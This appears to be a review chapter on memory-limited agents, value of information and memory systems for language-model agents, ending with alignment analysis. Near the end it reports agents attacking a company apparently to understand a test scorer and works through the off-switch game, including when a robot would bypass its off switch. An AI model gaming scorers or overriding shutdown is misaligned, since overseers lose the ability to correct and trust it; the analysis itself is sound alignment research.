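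Here $r$ measures how informative a single toss can be. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with coin A as with coin B, and tails is 1/1.5 times as likely, so $r = 1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$. The formula holds as long as $r^{m-1}$ is at least as large as the ratio of the more probable hypothesis to the less probable one. If the coins are equally likely, it simplifies to $1/(1+1.5^{m-1})$:

| Memory states | Lowest long-run error rate |
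|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 30.8% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% |

With two states, the agent can do no better after a million tosses than after one.

An agent with five states can come close to an error rate of 16.5% by arranging them in a row. It moves up one state after heads and down one after tails. It guesses coin A in the upper two states, coin B in the lower two, and either one at random in the middle. When a toss would move it away from either end of the row, it moves only one time in a hundred, at random. With coin A, heads are 1.5 times as common as tails. Over the four steps from bottom to top, this makes the agent spend $1.5^4 = 5.06$ times as long at the top as at the bottom. It spends very little time in between, and its error rate is 16.7%. If it always moved away from the ends when a toss allowed, it would spend more time in the less reliable middle states, and its error rate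 would be 27.5%.

The extra rule needs random numbers, and Hellman and Cover note that agents close to the limit generally have to update their memory at random. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that random updating can save any amount of memory. However many states a deterministic agent has, there is a problem on which it does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state agent that updates at random is almost always right. Cover also described an agent with four memory states whose error approaches zero, but its rules change over time, so it needs unlimited memory to keep track of the time.

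### Good memory rules that look like bias

At the top of the row, the five-state agent ignores 99% of the tosses that count against coin A. If the coin is A and the agent is at the bottom, it will stay there for 167 tosses on average before it moves. If two such agents at opposite ends watch the same ten tosses, five heads and five tails, each has a 95% chance of not moving. An end state is the only place where the agent can record that it has seen a lot of evidence for one coin, and it would lose that record if it left after every contrary toss. An observer might still accuse both agents of confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes.

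In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), Wilson reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that maximises expected payoff. The agent sees a series of signals and has a finite number of memory states. After each signal, the series has a fixed chance of ending, and when it ends the agent has to choose between two actions. Wilson finds that the best memory rules can produce several patterns that psychologists treat as biases, including confirmation bias and belief polarisation, in which people who see the same evidence come to disagree more.

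Such behaviour is therefore not enough to prove that an agent is irrational. Human confirmation bias may not have this origin, since people may discount evidence for other reasons, and a person who can write things down has far more than five memory states.

Payoffs also affect how much memory an agent needs to benefit from evidence. Suppose the two coins are equally likely, and the agent loses 9 if it wrongly guesses B and 1 if it wrongly guesses A, just as the keeper loses 9 from a missed frost and 1 from needless heating. An agent that always guesses A loses 0.5 on average. Weighting the two errors by their losses has the same effect in the formula as prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent can improve on always guessing A only if $2.25^{m-1}$ is above 9. With two or three memory states, it should ignore every toss. With four, it can reduce its average loss to 0.493, and with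 five to 0.414. If both errors had equal losses, the agent would need only two states to benefit from the same tosses.

In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) solve a version of the bandit problem under the same kind of limit. The agent's few memory states determine which machine it tries next, so its memory affects both what evidence it gets and how much it can keep.

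### Learning only what a good policy needs

Selective learning can also help, because finding the best action may take far more information than it is worth. In 2021 Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy proposed that an agent should choose what to learn as well as how to learn it. Their agent looks for a target action that depends on as little information about the environment as possible, measured by the mutual information between the two, and that falls short of the best action by no more than a set limit. It recalculates the target as its beliefs change.

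Suppose a heater has 1,024 settings in a row, and each is equally likely to be the best. Identifying the best one takes 10 bits. If any setting within 16 places of the best is good enough, the agent can divide the row into 32 blocks of 32 and use a setting in the middle of the right block. It then only has to learn which block contains the best setting, which takes 5 bits.

A looser target takes less information to learn but leaves a shortfall on every later decision. An agent that will use the heater for a week should therefore accept a looser target than one that will use it for years. The utility function determines how much each shortfall matters, and therefore which facts the agent can leave unlearned. Unlike Schwartzstein's student, this agent skips those facts because it has calculated that they would add little. The calculation relies on the agent's prior, so the agent can choose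 the wrong target if that prior gives too little weight to a large loss.

### Giving credit for looking

A learning agent also has to discover which acts of observation are useful, which is hard when the benefit comes much later. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that replaces a control board in an appliance. Before it unplugs several identical connectors, it has to look at which cable goes where. It benefits from having looked only hundreds of steps later, when it plugs the cables back in.

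One proposal is to credit the act of observing with the value of the information it provided. The agent keeps an archive of past episodes and learns how good each action was, given the full history. It then hides parts of the history and estimates how much worse its choice at a later decision would have been without them. It can therefore compare decisions with and without an observation using only episodes in which it made the observation.

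Suppose looking at two sockets takes the robot effort worth 0.1. Ten steps later, it gets 1 for choosing the right socket and 0 for the wrong one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, that reward counts for 0.904 of its value. If the robot looked but ignored what it saw, it would be right half the time, so looking would be worth −0.1 + 0.904 × 0.5 = 0.35. Using the information raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.904 × 0.5 = 0.45. Looking is therefore worth at least 0.80, compared with 0.45 for not looking. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, passes the later reward back one step at a time. Strauss and colleagues would use 0.80 as a lower bound on the estimate for looking, so that the credit reaches that action directly.

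The rule also handles observations whose combined value differs from the sum of their separate values. If several observations provide the same information, the rule credits the earliest. If two are useful only together, like the positions of the two switches that control a lamp, it credits both.

Strauss and colleagues would use the same quantity to decide which memories to retrieve. The best set of memories is the one that most improves the current decision, after subtracting a fixed penalty for each memory. To apply this rule exactly, the agent must know what the memories contain before it retrieves them. For example, a keeper that heats by default gains 1 by recalling a frost reading if the night is frost-free and nothing if it is frosty, but it can't tell which it is without the reading. Strauss and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the value from the memories the agent already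 holds, but they have not yet tested this approximation.

They prove that the floor never exceeds the true value of the observing action if the agent knows all the quantities exactly. If the agent uses estimates instead, errors could push the floor too high. They have not implemented the estimator for the value of information or the learning rule that uses the floor. They expect their floor to be less noisy than a simpler one that is at least as tight, but this is still a hypothesis.

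Their pilot experiment tested a retrieval mechanism called Memory Navigation. A pointer moves in small steps through memories that the agent has indexed by place and time, and the agent receives the memories the pointer reaches as if they were new observations. The team trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and not with the value of information. In a simulated maze where the agent has to remember a cue, these are the training steps each version needed to reach a mean return of 0.95 with a very short working memory:

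| Method | Training steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Navigation | 0.59 million | 6 |
| Retrieval by absolute position | 0.94 million | 6 |
| No retrieval | 1.38 million | 3 |

A model that could see its full history learned faster than all three. The pilot provides early evidence that moving a pointer through memory can work, but it used only one kind of maze and few runs. It provides no evidence about the proposed way of assigning credit.

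The designers gave the agents without retrieval almost no room to store anything, but these agents unexpectedly learned to solve the maze by using their own behaviour as a memory. Some waited for a different number of steps depending on the cue, and others turned back and forth in a pattern that depended on it. When they had to make the decision, they could work out the cue from the time or from their latest observations.

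Strauss and colleagues' method can assign value only to observations in the archive. Their proof assumes that the exploring agent takes every action with some positive probability, so it will sometimes look at the connectors even if it sees no reason to. A robot that never looked at them would have no observation of them to hide, so it couldn't learn from its archive that looking was worthwhile.

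## Decision value in the memory of language-model agents

A language model produces text in response to the contents of its context window, which has a limited length. A language-model agent uses such a model to hold conversations or carry out tasks, often over many sessions. Its full history rarely fits in the window, so many agents also store notes outside it. The agent, or a program around it, must decide what to store and which notes to put back into the window when a request arrives.

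A task score or training reward serves as utility for these agents. It is an external standard, like the one Russell and Subramanian use to judge programs. The agents don't calculate expected utilities, as the greenhouse program could, and their choices may not be consistent enough to fit any utility function.

The choice of reward affects what the agent learns. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about past conversations, such as whether John and James had studied together. The model learned to answer that question with "Yes" when the reward required an exact match with a reference answer, and with a long sentence that included its reasons when another language model judged the answers.

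### Similarity and usefulness

Many memory systems retrieve the notes most similar to the request, delete notes that nobody has used recently, or judge a summary by how faithfully it covers the conversation. None of these rules measures how a note affects the answer. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a hotel. The notes most similar to the request are about hotels, so the system may not retrieve the note that the user has a wheelchair, and the agent then books a hotel that the user can't use.

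Chen and Paracha measure usefulness by the difference a memory makes to the result. Let $y(x,M)$ be 1 if the agent succeeds at request $x$ with memory $M$, and 0 if it fails. The utility of the memory is

$$U(x,M) = y(x,M) - y(x,\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no memory. This resembles the formula for the value of an observation, but it uses what the agent actually does instead of the best possible decision. It can therefore be negative. In a test of personalised tasks that drew on several areas of a user's life, a system called Letta supplied notes that matched the user's true preferences better than those of any other memory system. Yet its agent completed only 55% of the tasks, compared with 61% for an agent without memory.

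### Original, retained and realised value

A memory can fail because it lacks the necessary information or because the agent uses it badly. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, separate these failures. They call the model that acts on a memory its reader. Let $R^*(M)$ be the lowest expected loss that any permitted reader could achieve with memory $M$, and $R(\pi,M)$ the expected loss of a particular reader $\pi$. For a full history $H$, they define

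$$\text{original value} = R^*(\varnothing) - R^*(H),$$
$$\text{retained value} = R^*(\varnothing) - R^*(M),$$
$$\text{realised value} = R(\pi,\varnothing) - R(\pi,M).$$

The original value minus the retained value is the decision loss from storing $M$ instead of the full history.

Their example has three projects, Quince, Rue and Verbena. Quince is either complete or not, and Rue's audit receipt is either valid or not. All four combinations are equally likely. Verbena can go ahead only if Quince is complete and Rue's receipt is valid. The agent must make a yes-or-no decision about each project. A wrong decision loses 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena.

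Without history, the agent is wrong half the time about each of Quince and Rue. It should hold Verbena back, which is wrong a quarter of the time. Each project adds an expected loss of 1/8, for a total of 3/8. The full history removes all this loss, so its original value is 3/8.

Now suppose the saved memory records only whether Quince is complete. The agent is then always right about Quince, but it can do no better than before on Rue or Verbena. The lowest expected loss is 1/4, so the memory retains a value of 1/8. A poor reader may still gain nothing from it. Lin and colleagues describe one that answers "no" for all three projects unless it has both facts. These are the values:

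| What the reader has | Value to the best reader | Value to the poor reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Quince's status only | 1/8 | 0 |
| Both facts | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Saving only the status of Rue's receipt would also retain 1/8. If a wrong decision about Rue lost more than a wrong decision about Quince, saving Rue's status would retain more than saving Quince's.

A reader can also gain more from a memory than the best reader would, because it did worse without the memory. Suppose a greenhouse keeper leaves the heater off whenever it has no frost reading, for an average loss of 2. An accurate reading reduces that loss to 0.2, a gain of 1.8. A keeper that would otherwise heat every night gains 0.8 from the same reading.

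We can't always divide the credit for an improvement between memory and reader. If the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a reader that always says 0 is wrong half the time, even if the answer is in its memory. A capable reader without a memory is also wrong half the time. Improving either one alone gains nothing, but improving both removes every error. Yan and colleagues found a milder interaction. Training the answering model raised its score by about 5 points when a small model managed the memory, and by about 16 when a stronger one did.

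### A pointer that contains no answer

An agent may be able to look up what it didn't save. In another example from Lin and colleagues, an archive has four records, each containing a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The agent will need one of them, and its memory stores only that record's address. Knowing the address doesn't help predict whether the answer is 0 or 1, so the mutual information between memory and answer is zero.

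With the address, the agent finds the answer in one read. Without it, the agent needs 2.5 reads on average to find the right record. If it can make only one read, it picks the right record a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess, so it is wrong with probability 3/8, which the address reduces to zero. The address and the archive are valuable together, like the positions of the two lamp switches, and measuring the information in the memory alone would not show this.

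An archive is worth keeping if the expected gain from using it exceeds the utility lost by keeping it. In the three-project example, suppose the agent remembers Quince's status, and looking up Rue's receipt lowers its utility by 1/4. If Quince is incomplete, Verbena can't go ahead anyway, so the receipt helps only with Rue and is worth 1/8, and the agent shouldn't look it up. If Quince is complete, the receipt settles both decisions and is worth 3/8, for a net gain of 1/8. Quince is complete half the time, so the expected gain from the archive is 1/16, and the agent should keep it if doing so lowers its utility by less than that.

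### Tests on 3,075 questions

Lin and colleagues measured realised value on three public sets of questions. LoCoMo, the set from the DeMem tests, and LongMemEval-S both concern long conversations, and PersonaMem tests whether an agent picks responses that suit a user's changing preferences. A language model wrote notes of at most 4,096 bytes on each history without seeing the questions. Two other conditions gave the reader passages retrieved from the original history by keyword, also up to 4,096 bytes, either alone or with the notes. These are the average scores:

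| What the reader has | LoCoMo, DeepSeek Flash | LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | LongMemEval-S, DeepSeek Flash | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini | PersonaMem, DeepSeek Flash | PersonaMem, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.457 | 0.365 |
| Notes | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.388 | 0.450 | 0.581 | 0.559 |
| Passages | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.410 | 0.418 | 0.569 | 0.503 |
| Notes and passages | 0.552 | 0.590 | 0.598 | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
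| Whole history | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.668 | 0.662 | 0.626 | 0.593 |

Notes and passages together did better than either alone, but the combined gain was smaller than the sum of their separate gains. On LongMemEval-S, the notes alone added 0.308 to DeepSeek's score, the passages alone added 0.330, and both together added 0.518.

These readers sometimes did worse with the whole history than with part of it, which a perfect reader could never do. On LoCoMo, the reversal came from questions that the conversation doesn't answer. On the other questions, readers scored about 0.02 higher with the whole history. DeepSeek scored 0.090 lower with the whole history than with the passages when it had to give a structured answer with its sources, but 0.011 higher when it had to give a short answer. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the score depends on the reader and its instructions as well as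 the memory.

Notes save processing only if the agent uses them repeatedly. On LoCoMo, using notes plus passages took about 2,300 input tokens (words or parts of words) per question, including those needed to write the notes, compared with 32,000 for the whole history. LongMemEval-S has only one question per history, so writing the notes took as much processing as they saved.

Updating notes can also make them worse. Lin and colleagues replayed 130 updates that DeepSeek had proposed to the records of invented projects. Accepting them all introduced new errors in 13 cases, while accepting an item only if it and everything it depended on passed a check introduced none. For 114 updates from GLM-5.3-Flash, accepting everything did no damage, and the rule's only effect was to block correct changes.

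Most of the team works for MemTensor, a company that builds memory systems. This commercial interest is less worrying than it would be in a product test, because the main study didn't compare the company's products with anyone else's. One model wrote all the notes in the study, so notes written by a different model could compare differently with passages.

### Leto

Chen and Paracha, of the cloud company DigitalOcean, built Leto to select memories for an agent by their predicted usefulness. Leto keeps every conversation, because losing a detail could harm many later answers, while keeping an unnecessary one only takes up space. It extracts short facts from the conversations and uses them as an index to the original messages. Between conversations, it writes a profile of the user's lasting preferences and, for long tasks, a summary of progress. The agent sees these regardless of the request.

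Each memory has an index $u$ between 0 and 1. Leto starts with a forecast $u_0$ and updates it after each use:

$$u = \frac{k\,u_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i}{k+n}.$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th use seemed to go well, for example because the user confirmed the answer, and 0 if it seemed to go badly. The constant $k$ determines how much weight the forecast keeps. Leto supplies a retrieved memory only if its index reaches a threshold.

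Suppose the forecast is 0.6, $k$ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. One correction from the user lowers the index to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and Leto stops supplying the memory. The correction may have been about another memory in the same answer, since Leto applies the outcome to all of them. But Leto can't detect this, because it gets no further observations of a memory it never supplies. Schwartzstein's student has the same problem with a variable he never notices. Leto keeps the original messages, so a designer could bring the memory back by changing the threshold. Leto could also experiment by occasionally supplying memories with low scores.

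Chen and Paracha compared Leto with six other memory systems and several simpler methods. The table shows percentages of successes:

| Test | Leto | Best other memory system | Passages similar to the request | Whole history | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval (following a stated preference) | 60.5 | 44.2 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| PERMA (personalised tasks) | 76.5 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
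| MemoryArena (linked tasks) | 18.3 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| LoCoMo | 71.8 | 67.9 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 4.6 |
| LongMemEval-S | 73.2 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 51.6 | 6.4 |

Leto's large lead on PrefEval is probably due largely to the profile, which puts the user's preferences in front of the agent every time. When the agent was given the whole history, which also contained the preference, it followed the preference only 3.3% of the time. On MemoryArena, Leto's lead over the next memory system is too small to be meaningful. On LoCoMo, simple retrieval did better than Leto, perhaps because the questions usually make clear what to look for.

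These results are evidence for the whole design, but not for updating the index, because Chen and Paracha didn't test Leto without the updates. They call the index a heuristic priority rather than an estimate of $U$, but they did measure $U$ for the whole system. In MemoryArena's shopping tasks, Leto turned failure into success in 15.3% of steps and success into failure in 8.0%.

### An untested framework

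Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, describe how an agent could choose all its memory operations by their long-term effects. At each step, the agent is in a state $S_t$, which includes the current request and the memory. It chooses an action $A_t$, which consists of what to read, what to add and what to delete. It then receives new information $W_{t+1}$, such as the next request. The aim is to maximise

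$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(S_t, A_t, W_{t+1})\right],$$

where $C$ is the step's contribution to task success, less any storage cost, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps.

Separate policies propose additions and deletions. Each proposal includes an estimate of its long-term value and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. A final policy compares the proposals and can block a deletion if the uncertainty is high. A rule that deletes every note below a similarity threshold can't distinguish notes of low value from notes of uncertain value.

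An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to keep a note just because the note's value is uncertain, but it does have a reason to keep the note for now if it can learn more about that value. Suppose a note is equally likely to add 0.1 or 0.9 to the agent's utility in later tasks, and storing it permanently would reduce utility by 0.6. The note's expected value is 0.5, so an agent that has to decide now should delete it. If the agent could wait and find out which value is right, it would store the note only if the value were 0.9, for a net gain of 0.3. That happens half the time, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces utility by less than 0.15.

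Sun and colleagues present the framework as a way to organise research, not as an algorithm, and did not test it. They list learning the value estimates as an unsolved problem, because deleting a note may not cause an error until a hundred steps later. Calculating a value for every possible operation might also be too slow.

### Training memory by task reward

Reinforcement learning can adapt an agent's memory to later tasks without explicitly calculating value. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift towards such training, though much of the work it covers still relies on hand-written rules or instructions.

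In Memory-R1, a model reads each new fact from a conversation and decides whether to add it, use it to update an existing note, delete a note or do nothing. A second model then answers a question from the notes, and the first receives a reward if the answer is right. Yan and colleagues used only 152 training questions. In one example, a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. The untrained model treated this as a contradiction and deleted the note about Buddy, while the trained model updated the note to include both dogs. In a similar case, the trained model kept the fact that a user liked turtles after learning that she was allergic to them. These examples suggest that the model learned from the reward to combine compatible facts, but the team chose them as illustrations.

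Another language model scored the answers to LoCoMo questions as follows:

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which relies on instructions | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Training to imitate GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat Mem0, but its lead over imitation was at most 4 points, and one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms did worse than imitation. The team also trained the answering model, so these scores don't isolate the effect of better notes. The trained system also improved on two other sets of conversations without further training, but both sets still tested memory for past dialogue.

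*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler memory. A model read a long text in pieces of 5,000 tokens and rewrote a 1,024-token memory after each piece. It could see the question throughout, so it had to learn to keep what it needed to answer and drop the rest. It received a reward only if its final answer was right. The smaller of the two trained models answered 81% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 72% on texts of 3.5 million. Without training, the same procedure did much worse as the texts grew longer.

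The skill carried over to other question sets, where the smaller model scored 48.2 on average, compared with 34.7 for the model it started from. It carried over less well to summarizing documents. On government reports, the smaller model barely improved, from 19.26 to 19.34, though the larger one rose from 19.04 to 21.80.

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, trained a model to manage a memory made up of a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. The model did not see the questions in advance. Its reward combined correct answers with bonuses for valid commands, short memories and notes that another model judged appropriate. Training raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.642, but the memory also grew from 3,900 to 7,900 tokens, so the model had learned to store more as well as to choose better. Without the bonus for appropriate notes, the score was only 0.543,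 which shows that rewarding correct answers was not enough by itself.

Changing the weight on short memories changed what the model kept. In the table, "factual passages" are texts the model later had to answer questions about, and "labelled examples" are sentences it had to learn from to classify new ones.

| Weight on short memories | Tokens stored from factual passages | Score | Tokens stored from labelled examples | Score |
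|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,100 | 0.786 | 6,500 | 0.658 |
| 0.2 | 9,800 | 0.822 | 800 | 0.176 |
| 0.4 | 8,800 | 0.691 | 1,400 | 0.405 |

With a weight of 0.2 on brevity, the model dropped most of the labelled examples and kept nearly all of the factual text. This lowered its total reward. The original examples took up about 6,100 tokens, so the shorter memory gained roughly 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.19 for brevity but lost 0.48 in accuracy. The reward function determines what the model should keep, but the model doesn't always learn to keep it during training.

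Wang and colleagues then tested the model on histories of up to 474,000 tokens, though it had trained on at most 30,000. Its average score was 0.592, compared with 0.502 for simple retrieval. The new tests covered the same broad kinds of task as the training, except for tasks in which new information contradicts old notes. The model also stored about three fifths as many tokens as were in the original histories, so it did not have to forget much.

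All these systems must determine which memory operations deserve credit for a correct answer, a problem similar to crediting a robot for looking at cables before it unplugs them. MemAgent gives every rewriting step the same credit, including any that lost useful information. *Mem-T* (2026) points out that any given note is irrelevant to most questions, and rewards the agent for writing notes that it later used to reach a correct answer. Designers still supply some rules directly. *Memory-R2* (2026) instructs the model to delete a note only if a new fact proves it false, not merely outdated.

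### Why the scores are hard to compare

MemAgent scored above 70% at every length in its developers' tests, but averaged 0.198 in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The tasks and the timing of the questions both differed. Wang and colleagues described the task to MemAgent but asked each question only after it had read everything, so it couldn't select its notes for that question. MemAgent also had a memory of about 900 tokens, compared with 129,000 for their own system. With about 140 times the storage, their system should do better on questions that come after the reading, even if it selects what to store no better.

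The developers of each system ran most of these comparisons themselves, and their versions of the same baseline can score very differently. On LoCoMo, retrieval from the raw conversation scored 14% with LLaMA in the Memory-R1 tests and 75% in the Leto tests. The teams used different language models and set up retrieval separately, so a system's lead over retrieval in one paper is weak evidence of how it would rank in another.

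Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In all three projects, the model did better after training with task reward, which is good evidence that such training can improve memory for similar tasks. It is less clear whether trained models make better use of a given amount of storage, since only MemAgent kept memory size fixed.

Many of the tests also use a fixed list of questions, whereas in a real conversation the agent's behaviour affects what the user asks next. For example, an agent that forgets a constraint may have to ask about it again. Lin and colleagues construct a case in which two agents do equally well on the fixed questions, but either could be much better in live use, depending on how users respond.

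## Consequences for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them. A designer who gives an agent an objective also determines, perhaps unintentionally, which observations are worth seeking and which the agent can forget without loss. These observations include how people score the agent, whether they want to stop it, and whether they have changed their instructions.

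### What an objective makes worth knowing

A designer needs probabilities and utilities to calculate the value of an observation, and these are often unavailable. But the designer may know which variables affect which others, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows what can be inferred from that alone. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. One variable is the agent's decision, one or more are utilities, and the rest describe the world. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

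The greenhouse with a switch that may fix the morning display at "no damage" has a small diagram:

- Frost and the decision have arrows to crop damage.
- Crop damage, the decision and the state of the switch (working or broken) have arrows to the display.
- The crop keeper's utility has arrows from crop damage and the decision. The display keeper's utility has arrows from the display and the decision.

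To find out whether a variable $X$ could be worth observing, we add an arrow from $X$ to the decision $D$. Let $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ be everything the agent then observes, and $\mathbf{U}^D$ the utilities that the decision can affect. The observation is worthless if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

which means that $X$ tells the agent nothing more about those utilities once it has its other observations and its decision. We can check this by tracing every path between $X$ and the utilities, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path closes the path if the agent knows it. The rule is the opposite where two arrows meet head to head: that variable closes the path unless the agent knows it or something it affects.

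For the crop keeper, the only path from the switch to utility that avoids the decision runs through the display and back to crop damage. This path is closed because two arrows meet at the display, which the agent has not yet seen. Testing the switch therefore has no value to the crop keeper, whatever the probabilities are. For the display keeper, an open path runs from the switch through the display to utility, so the test can have value. This agrees with the values calculated earlier, 0 for the crop keeper and 0.5 for the display keeper.

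Everitt and colleagues prove that no test using the diagram alone can improve on this one. If the test doesn't rule out an observation, and the decision can affect utility, then the observation has value under some probabilities and utilities. In the simplest case, the observation is a coin toss and the agent gets a utility of 1 for matching it. If the open path includes a variable where arrows meet, the proof uses an arrangement like the lamp with two switches, where the agent must combine observations that are useless separately.

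But an open path shows only that information can have value. A frost forecast that is right 60% of the time has an open path to the keeper's utility but is worth nothing, as we saw. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, that the designer has to know the causal relationships, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in diagrams. Their conclusions also concern optimal policies, so a badly trained agent may seek useless information or overlook useful information.

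Removing an input can give an agent reason to look for a substitute. In an example from the same paper, a university uses a program to predict students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, while gender affects neither. Race is not worth observing if the program has the school as an input, but the best predictions may still depend on race because race affects the school. If the university hides the school from the program, this dependence disappears, but race becomes worth observing.

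An automatic scorer has the same place in a diagram as the greenhouse display. The agent's output and the scoring rule both affect the score, so an agent that values the score can have reason to investigate the rule. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. This does not show that the agents had a fixed utility function that valued the score, because many objectives would make the scorer worth understanding in that situation. The behaviour could also have been a habit from training that the agents would not follow consistently elsewhere. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

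Diagrams can also show what an agent might have reason to influence. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. In a program that recommends posts to maximise clicks, one such path runs through users' opinions. Its designers could remove the path by instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model of the users' original preferences predicts. *MONA* (2025) applies this test to a reinforcement learning method. At each step, an ordinary agent can have reason to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has reason to influence only the state and rewards of that step.

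In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws such a diagram of its own task, consults it before acting and revises it afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Diagrams for agents that forget

Everitt and colleagues' test covers a single decision, and *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends it to several. The procedure deletes worthless arrows into decisions one at a time, because deleting one can make another worthless. The test is exact for observations of the world if the agent can choose each later rule without knowing which rules it followed earlier.

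An agent with little memory often fails this condition. Suppose the greenhouse program stores one bit at noon and can read only that bit in the evening. "Heat if the bit is 1" is a good evening rule only if the noon rule stores 1 for frost, so the program can't choose either rule without knowing the other.

In the simplest example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024), an agent sees a coin and makes a first decision. It later sees only that first decision, and gets 1 if its second decision matches the coin. The first decision can serve as a memory of the coin, and seeing it raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1. Earlier graphical tests could not determine whether seeing it could have value. Carey and colleagues prove that one condition in the strongest existing test is necessary for a wide class of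 diagrams, but it is still unknown whether the whole test is complete. A designer can therefore use diagrams to prove that some memories are worthless, but may not be able to identify every worthless memory this way.

Carey and colleagues also point out that some optimal policy ignores a human overseer's corrective instruction if the instruction does not reach the agent through any observation that is valuable to it.

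### The off-switch game

An instruction to stop can be valuable to an agent that is unsure of its objective. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot considering an action with utility $U$ to a human. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know $U$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game in which chance first draws $U$ and only the human learns its value.

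The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action's utility $U$ is equally likely to be +3 or −1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, an informed human will allow the action only if it is worth +3, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 on average. The robot should leave the off switch working, because letting the human decide is worth 0.5 more than acting at once.

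Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. A robot that could never learn more about $U$ would behave the same if it replaced its uncertainty with the average, 1. Uncertainty matters here because the human's decision is evidence about $U$. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, the decision would provide no evidence, and waiting would be worth only 0.5.

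### Human error and certain agents

People make mistakes, and the robot has less to gain from waiting as it becomes more certain. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whatever the action is worth:

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +3 | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
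| 80% | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.27 |
| 90% | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| 99% | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.82 |

With this human, the robot should bypass the switch once its probability exceeds about 86%. If that probability starts at 50%, the robot should wait only if the human errs less than 25% of the time.

In general, a robot that would otherwise act should wait only if the human's objection would make the action's expected utility negative. If the robot is initially 90% sure that the action is good, an objection from the fallible human lowers that probability to 32%, but the action's expected utility is still 0.29, so the robot would go ahead if it could overrule the human. Good's theorem doesn't give the robot a reason to preserve the off switch here, because the theorem assumes that an agent is free to disregard what it observes, and the robot gives up that freedom by waiting.

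Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human is less likely to be wrong when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. In the example with equal chances of +3 and −1, a human with $\beta = 1$ blocks the good action 5% of the time and allows the bad one 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth 1.29, still better than acting. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.2, the robot should bypass the switch.

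If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, waiting is better than the robot's next best option by

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

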